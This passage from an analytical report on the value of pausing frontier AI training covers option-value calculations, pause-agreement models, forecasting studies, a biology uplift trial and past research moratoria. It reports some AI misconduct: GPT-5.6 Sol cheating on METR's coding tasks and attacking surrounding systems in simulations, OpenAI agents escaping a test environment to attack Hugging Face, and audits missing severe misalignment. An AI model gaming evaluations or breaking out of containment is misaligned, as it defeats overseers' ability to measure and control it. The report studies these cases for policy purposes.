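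Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the value of a global catastrophe, and thinks liability would work best against smaller disasters. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, from 11 to 39 if the deposit were 250. But his two racers are sovereign states, and no existing authority could hold their deposits. He also suggests that they agree in advance to share the gains, which would reduce the prize for going first, but that agreement would need enforcement too.

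### How long a mutual pause can last

Rival states could also agree to pause together. Li Gan's earlier paper had a single regulator, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their systems for up to 36 months, continue safety research, and pay for inspections to detect cheating.

The follower is six months behind, but it would need a year to overtake a leader that had stopped. About four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as it catches up. Both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A programme that started two years into the pause would need less than six months to overtake the leader.

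Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1, the value of an open race. Neither country therefore gains by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. If a secret programme needs w months to succeed and inspectors would find it at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The smaller w is, the higher m must be to keep this chance at 32 percent, and the more expensive inspections become.

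| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the pause is worth less to the countries than the open race, so they would stop paying for inspections. Even before then, an inspection system that only just deters cheating would miss about two-thirds of secret advances. Both countries could also still race at any point, since neither would pause if it expected the other to race.

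Month 18.9 is a result of the model's assumptions, not a forecast. The scenario's main numbers, including the six-month lag, are again judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of inspections himself, and writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. He tests how the date depends on these choices.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can continue |
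|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause never starts |
| A country needs two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause never starts |
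| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The pause loses support over time in every version of the model where it can start, but how long this takes varies widely. The timing matters for a plan such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. If researchers need five years to learn what the two governments want to know, an agreement that lasts 19 months will end too soon.

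A race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in the main example, but with the scenario's own risks, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent risk. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, so inspections would not deter the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the pause is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a race is less dangerous and the countries will not give up much to avoid it. At the original cost of inspections, the agreement then lasts almost no time.

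Gan also assumes that a country wins something valuable by overtaking its paused rival. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the beginning would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, because it progresses faster once it restarts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and the pause would be easier to keep.

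Rivalry also changes which domestic rules look sensible. The cap on monthly risk lowered the risk by about 10 points in Gan's earlier paper, but if the follower is racing, it raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the two countries then run very capable systems at the same time. A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the chance to 29 percent, and a mutual pause to 27 percent. All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7.

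### Is a law the irreversible step?

Lawmakers also have the option to wait and regulate AI later. In the AEI essay on the value of waiting, Will Rinehart treats the loss of that option as a drawback of any new rule. He adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. American agencies already have more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, along with powers to protect consumers and recall products. He thinks detection matters more than prevention for risks to human existence.

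The argument works only if a law is hard to undo, which Rinehart implies but does not argue. Winter and Bullock (2026) offer some support for this in *Radical Optionality*. They think that rules tend to be "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", and that governments are bad at predicting technology. The personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

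These rules aged badly, but a legislature can amend or repeal them, even if slowly. Some government decisions are very easy to reverse. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests to the government, and the government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Legislatures can also write laws that expire unless renewed. A bad law does harm, but governments can usually still change course afterward, which would be impossible after human extinction.

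Failing to legislate can remove options if a catastrophe happens in the meantime. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh observes that most of economics concerns mistakes from which people can recover, such as a bad policy that a government later repeals. He also explains that governments might wait too long because they pay for prevention now, while most of the benefits go to people in other countries or not yet born. Delay can therefore be rational for each government but disastrous for everyone. Many rich countries had seen several outbreaks of new diseases before Covid-19, but still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity when it arrived.

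Waiting has quasi-option value, in Arrow and Fisher's sense, only if lawmakers will learn something and then act on it. A legislature that delays because prevention is expensive does not meet that condition. Detection, which Rinehart emphasizes, likewise helps only if somebody has the power and time to respond. Existing law may not provide that power. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

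### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid detailed rules for now, but they want governments to prepare to make them. They assume that AI could within ten years transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what its dangers will be. They also assume that AI's military uses mean it will need some oversight, and that a government needs years to build the capacity for it. A government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

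Their proposals are mainly about information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers even if their employer had broken no law. Government institutes would test models and share results with allies. Regulators could update definitions such as "frontier model" without a new statute, and some rules would take effect only if a stated event occurred, such as a model reaching a certain capability.

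Winter and Bullock think that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. For example, the Biden administration's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Since the main cost is public money, they argue that governments should spend almost without limit. In their view, the transition is so important that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be justified by the remaining chance of improving it. This argument holds for measures that can only help or waste money. But an agency with new staff and powers may also use them badly, and Winter and Bullock themselves warn against counterproductive intervention.

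This capacity is valuable partly because it lets a country respond to cheating quickly. In Gan's example, a mutual pause can last until month 18.9 if a country responds at once, but only until month 14.8 if it takes a month.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is limited because frontier training continues while the government prepares. In the worked example, training now is worth 49 and waiting to learn is worth 90. Being able to contain a dangerous system at a loss of 100 raises the value of training now to 89. If preparation provides that ability only half the time, training now is worth 69. If the danger is a system that escapes before anyone can respond, training now is still worth 49. The proposal is therefore strongest against dangers that build up or give warning, and it helps with a sudden loss of control only if the government uses its information to stop the training first.

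They oppose a ban on frontier development on its merits as well as for political reasons. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian countries and that AI might prevent other disasters. They also point out that new technologies have usually benefited society. That record is weak evidence about extinction, because no one would be alive to look back on a technology that had caused it.

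### What official guidance asks for

American agencies use Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to analyse proposed rules. In 2023, OMB replaced the edition of 17 September 2003 with a new one through a notice in the Federal Register. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new edition in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

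The 2003 circular tells agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lack important data. If time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, they can count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting immediately. They must also count any harm that the delay does to health, safety or the environment. The irreversible costs are mainly those of complying with a rule, so the option value of waiting usually counts against regulating now, as Rinehart argues. But a rule that delays a training run is itself a way of waiting, because the run is the step that might be irreversible.

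The British Treasury's Green Book includes real options analysis among its methods for valuing the flexibility to change course. The OECD chapter sets out the calculation as a decision tree that compares committing now with waiting and then making the best choice for each possible finding. Like Fisher and Hanemann, it warns against adding quasi-option value to the total as a separate benefit.

The chapter's formula also subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting. In the worked example, this gives the real option value, 41, rather than the quasi-option value, 50. Analysts should therefore say which of the two they are reporting.

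### Entering the value for a training delay

Suppose an analyst is assessing a rule that would delay a training run for a year while researchers test the system. She uses the figures from the worked example, with a test that catches 60 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. If nothing else went wrong, delay would be worth 61 with the test and 40 without it.

She then allows for other decision-makers. She estimates a 20 percent chance that a foreign developer trains an equally risky system during the year, in which case the outcome would be worth 49 whatever her own government did. She also estimates a 10 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent, which would make the domestic system worth 0. Delay with the test is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 61 + 0.2 × 49, or 53.7. Administering the rule would reduce this value by 2.

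| | No expiry date | With an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (train now) | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Delay without the test | 38.6 | 41.8 |
| Delay with the test | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Postponement value | −10.4 | −7.2 |
| Quasi-option value | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| Cost of administering the rule | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Net gain from the rule | 2.7 | 7.6 |

The second column assumes that the expiry date removes the risk of a permanent delay. The totals of 53.7 and 58.6 already include the postponement and quasi-option values, which are shown to explain the net gain.

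The result depends on how dangerous the foreign developer's system is. If that system had a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, the rule would be worse than no rule even with an expiry date, because the domestic developer would give up its place to a more dangerous rival. On those figures, the rule is worthwhile only if the chance that the foreign developer goes first is below about 14 percent. This again assumes that the domestic run would have stopped the foreign one. If both would train anyway, the comparison has to include the danger from both systems.

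## Forecasts and model tests: how much waiting is likely to reveal

To value a training delay, an analyst needs to know how much people would learn during it. The worked example simply assumed that the test caught 60 percent of dangerous systems. Quasi-option value depends on how far the planner's belief could move before she decides again, and on whether it could cross the point at which her choice changes. With a loss of 500 and a benefit of 100, the planner should train the system after waiting if she thinks its chance of being dangerous is below one in six. News that moved her estimate from 5 percent to 10, or from 40 to 30, would have no value because it would not change her choice.

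Forecasters can estimate in advance how much a finding would change their forecasts, and tests of existing models give some idea of how clear real findings are.

### What forecasters expected to learn by 2030

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

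The Institute then looked for evidence that would move them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1 percent. The other eleven, whose median was 25 percent, were safety researchers and generalists worried about AI, many of them recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

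By the end, the two groups' median estimates were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the risk. For the most promising ones, each participant forecast how likely the event was and what the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's estimate of the risk if it did not happen.

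They scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. In the study's examples, the score matches the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is sure either way and highest at 50 percent:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Let p be her present estimate, c the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ her estimates if it does and if it does not. The score is then

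H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀).

Suppose she is at 25 percent and thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. She would move to about 6 percent if it happened and about 30 percent if it did not. Learning whether it happens should then remove about 5 percent of her uncertainty. The Institute calls this score the "value of information", but it measures only how far beliefs move, whereas economists use the phrase for how much a decision improves.

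Participants' own best questions had a median score of about 5 percent among the concerned and 10 percent among the sceptics, but the best question varied from person to person. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the best for the concerned group as a whole had a median score of 2.4 percent, and the best for the sceptics 1.2 percent. Both were about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds, which leaves open what evidence would persuade those people. Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether the American government would require tests before deployment and whether American economic growth would average 4 percent.

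The table gives the median answers to four of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the two estimates in a cell need not average to the group's starting point.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens / if not, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens / if not, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
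| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| A panel accepts that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

The question in the first row reduced the disagreement between the two groups the most. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach that finding. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

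The last row doesn't show that a six-month pause would by itself more than halve the risk. Most participants seem to have been forecasting a world that had agreed to a pause, and such a world would probably be more careful in other ways too.

### Would any of these answers change a decision?

Suppose a planner holds the concerned group's beliefs about the next AI system and faces the stakes in the worked example. She starts with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, which is above the one-in-six threshold, so she would not train the system. After the evaluation her estimate would be either 25 or 23 percent, and she still would not train it. A sceptical planner would train it at either 0.1 or 1 percent. The answer that does most to narrow their disagreement therefore has no value to either planner, because it would not change either decision.

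Being able to wait for the answer to the question about alignment researchers is worth about 13 to the concerned planner. There is a one-in-five chance that the answer would lower her estimate to 6 percent, and training would then be worth 0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 500, or 64. But she would be relying on the conclusions of five people, who would need evidence to reach them.

These results depend on the stakes. The evaluators' finding would change the sceptical planner's choice if a catastrophe were between 99 and 999 times as bad as a safe system is good. Somebody who counts the loss of all future generations might well put the ratio that high. For the concerned planner, it would do so only if the ratio were between about 3 and 3.4. The evaluators' work could therefore be worth more to a sceptic who counts future generations than to someone already alarmed.

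Sceptics also expect any danger to come much later. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. If the sceptics are right, waiting a few years would reveal little about a danger that is centuries away.

### Looking for better questions

The small scores could mean that the participants had asked the wrong questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their own estimates.

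Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The best question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, still removed only 6.3 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. The next best, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing their assets or preventing them from voting.

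Nobody would want to get this information by letting the events happen, and a pause in training would not produce it. Laboratory tests for dangerous abilities are a safer source, but a pause also changes what their results mean. Concerned participants would have been reassured if tests had found no dangerous abilities by 2030, because that result would have followed years of progress. If developers had paused in the meantime, the same result would be weaker evidence about the next, stronger system.

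Both studies had so few participants that their rankings of questions are uncertain. Some answers also changed with the amount of thought. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant estimated that the risk would be 37 percent after two AI disasters with growing death tolls. In a longer forecast on a more carefully worded version of the question, the estimate was 17 percent. Both studies predate 2025, so the participants had not seen an AI attack like the one that OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026, and might give different answers now.

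Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe either. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. These studies are good evidence of how thoughtful people expected to change their minds, but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

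### A laboratory trial with too few successes

One fear about AI is that it could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this directly. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

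Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other results favoured AI slightly. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

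The trial was the largest of its kind, but it was too small given how few successes there were. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a planner had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing. The trial had a 64 percent chance of finding no significant difference if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if it did nothing. Finding no significant difference should lower her belief in a doubling only from 50 percent to about 40. If she had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, her belief in a tripling should fall from 50 percent to about 22. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as this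 one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial's null result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one, and the trial tested only models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since people will get better at using AI and newer models make fewer errors.

### How far the trial moved forecasters

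The Institute's 2026 survey measured how people responded to this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome before they knew it. The median forecaster expected success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 percent.

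The survey also asked for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together.

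Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply. If 25 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with only 5 percent of those without it, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3 percent.

None of these movements would change the decision of the planner in the worked example, who changes her mind at one in six, but they could change a smaller decision. Suppose a safeguard on AI models would cost $2 billion a year and halve the chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. If the annual chance of that outbreak were 0.3 percent, the safeguard would prevent an average of $1.5 billion of damage a year and would not be worthwhile. At 0.7 percent, it would prevent an average of $3.5 billion a year and would be worthwhile.

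If a repeat of the trial had a 1 percent chance of finding the larger effect, it would be worth 0.01 × $1.5 billion, or $15 million, to whoever decides about the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $10 billion a year, even an estimate of 1.3 percent would not justify it, so no result would change the decision and the trial would be worth nothing for that purpose.

Forecasters did not expect the larger effect soon. They predicted that about 7 percent of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated the results of the first trial, so their record on this question is poor.

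Computer-based tests give more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results like these would also raise experts' estimates of the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A planner who saw only the computer tests could reasonably be several times as worried as one who saw only the laboratory trial. The trial is closer to what a planner wants to know, but the computer tests are much quicker to repeat.

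### Trials and release schedules

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR post by one of its co-authors (2026). Developers usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. A pause in frontier training would reduce this problem because the tested models would still be the newest when the results arrived.

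The co-author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Some models would be in use before any trial had covered them. This is tolerable if a developer can strengthen its safeguards when a trial finds a problem, and if the harm in the meantime is small. The co-author says this schedule fails for releases that nobody can take back and when the stakes between trials are too high. Frontier training is such a case if a trained system might escape.

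### A measurement that depended on the scoring

METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

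Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes tests on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

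Leaving the runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, R&D World reports, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Many of the runs were on the longest tasks, so leaving them out removed some of the most useful data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Whether such a result helps depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator had promised to stop training once a model's time horizon passed eight hours. All three estimates are above eight hours, so she could act without deciding how to count cheating. If her limit were 40 hours, the developer could continue under METR's usual rule but would have to stop under the other two methods. The regulator and the developer would then be arguing over the scoring rule, on which they have opposite interests. She could avoid that by choosing the rule before anyone saw the results.

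The failed measurement also showed that the model often broke the rules, which METR had not set out to measure. A planner should therefore have raised her estimate of the model's tendency to cheat, even as she became less certain of its ability.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for such results. METR needed access from OpenAI to run the test, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR still published an unwelcome finding. But readers cannot know how often a developer would refuse approval, so the absence of bad news from such tests is weaker evidence than it would be if the tester needed no permission.

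### Faults that the tests missed

Anthropic has published a case in which a clean test result would have misled a planner. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up, in which the model can succeed only by going beyond the permitted targets.

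One missed fault doesn't show how often audits catch them, but it is a reason not to treat a clean audit as close to proof that a model has no faults. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

The audits improved partly because researchers learned what to look for from incidents that occurred during use. Researchers can now run the new tests on existing models during a pause. But the tests cover only a kind of fault that somebody has already seen, and Anthropic writes that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

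### Automated safety research

Tests can also measure how well protective measures work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, used as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce ten faults in other models' behaviour, including deception and flattery. The fixes did not weaken the models' other abilities. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked on.

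For each fault, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent.

In the worked example, waiting beats training now if research removes more than 15 percent of the danger, even if the planner learns nothing else. If the real danger fell by the same share as the gap on the test, either result would justify waiting. If only part of the improvement carried over to real use, the automated result would justify waiting when that part exceeded about 18 percent, and the human result when it exceeded 75 percent. Nobody has measured how much carries over. Researchers already knew how to test for the faults in the experiment, so the share could be much lower for a fault like the one that Anthropic's audits missed.

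The result could count for or against a pause. If automated researchers can try many methods at once, safety research may depend more on computing power than on time, which weakens the case for a pause. But these researchers could also make each month of a pause much more productive. They exist only because developers trained more capable models, which gives some support to pausing later rather than earlier.

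### Preparing tests before a pause

The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent filters for dangerous weapons requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The same reasoning applies to tests. Researchers needed more than a year to prepare and run the biology trial, although participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory. A six-week pause would be too short even for the laboratory work.

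A short pause can therefore produce only the information that existing tests can provide. If researchers had already recruited participants, checked the tasks and fixed the scoring rules, the same six weeks would reveal much more. Most of that preparation can be done while training continues. A government that expects to consider a pause can start preparing now and publish in advance which results would lead it to allow training and which would lead it to extend the delay.

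## The record of pauses: what was learned and what it changed

Scientists and governments have sometimes stopped a line of research because they did not know how dangerous it was, and in 2026 AI developers began to do the same. These pauses show what people learned while they waited and whether they acted on it. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies best to a pause that starts with a question, produces an answer, and could end differently depending on that answer.

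### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, could infect people and spread. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

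As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They had almost no new data on the hazard, but they had ideas for containing it, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They recommended resuming most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

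The moratorium therefore brought protection but very little information, which came later from experiments done under the new precautions. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines by then, and relaxed them further in the following years. The biologists could learn from small experiments because they expected to be able to contain any failure.

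The seven-month pause probably delayed little, since most recombinant DNA research went on. The guidelines more clearly hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory for the required containment. Its rivals at Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and made human insulin first.

Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than some scientists had feared. That does not make the moratorium a mistake, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake if the house never burns down. But the moratorium is weak evidence about how a pause would go if the danger were real, because nothing learned afterwards gave scientists a reason to stop again.

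### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, some virologists alter viruses to see which mutations would make them more dangerous. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

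The main unknown was the probability that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such influenza work in one laboratory would cause 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this work, calculated that an infected laboratory worker would pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years.

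NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its 2016 report ranked experiments by risk but could not give reliable absolute probabilities, partly because there was little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. An advisory board then recommended extra scrutiny for a small class of experiments. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

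After 38 months, the government had a better way of deciding but still did not know the probability it had set out to learn. It later funded influenza research of the kind it had halted. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, so the 2017 procedure had not settled the matter.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers had also announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work to make bird flu transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted a year. As people who fear an indefinite ban on AI point out, a short pause can last longer than planned, though this one did end.

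### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 had two causes. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four other targets, which OpenAI did not name. Then, on 7 August, the company said that Astra, an unreleased model, might cross the Critical threshold in its safety rules. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The rules call for halting development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

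OpenAI therefore had to find out how capable Astra was and whether its own systems could contain such a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and meanwhile did smaller-scale training and evaluations to test its safeguards and see how its models behaved.

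That arrangement combines learning by waiting with learning by use. OpenAI gave up the step it considered most dangerous while continuing with smaller ones that could inform that step. The method works only if small runs reveal the ways a large run would go wrong, which nobody can confirm before doing the large run.

The company restarted the big run on 28 August and reported its results on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests showed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. But in a simulated version of the July test, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 percent of runs. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

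The tests therefore raised OpenAI's estimate of what Astra could do and lowered its estimate of what Astra would do. The company's rule made restarting depend on its safeguards, so the bad news about capability did not lengthen the pause. This made the good news about behaviour very important, but a test of behaviour is weaker evidence than a test of ability. One successful attack shows that a model has the ability, but a model that makes no attempt during a test may still make one later. Even after 100 runs without an attempt, the true rate of attempts could be about 3 percent.

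OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. The new monitoring permanently adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer that would eventually have needed this monitoring anyway loses less from the pause than one that would have gone without it.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic was slower to say it was pausing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had once committed to stop training if its models' abilities outpaced its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

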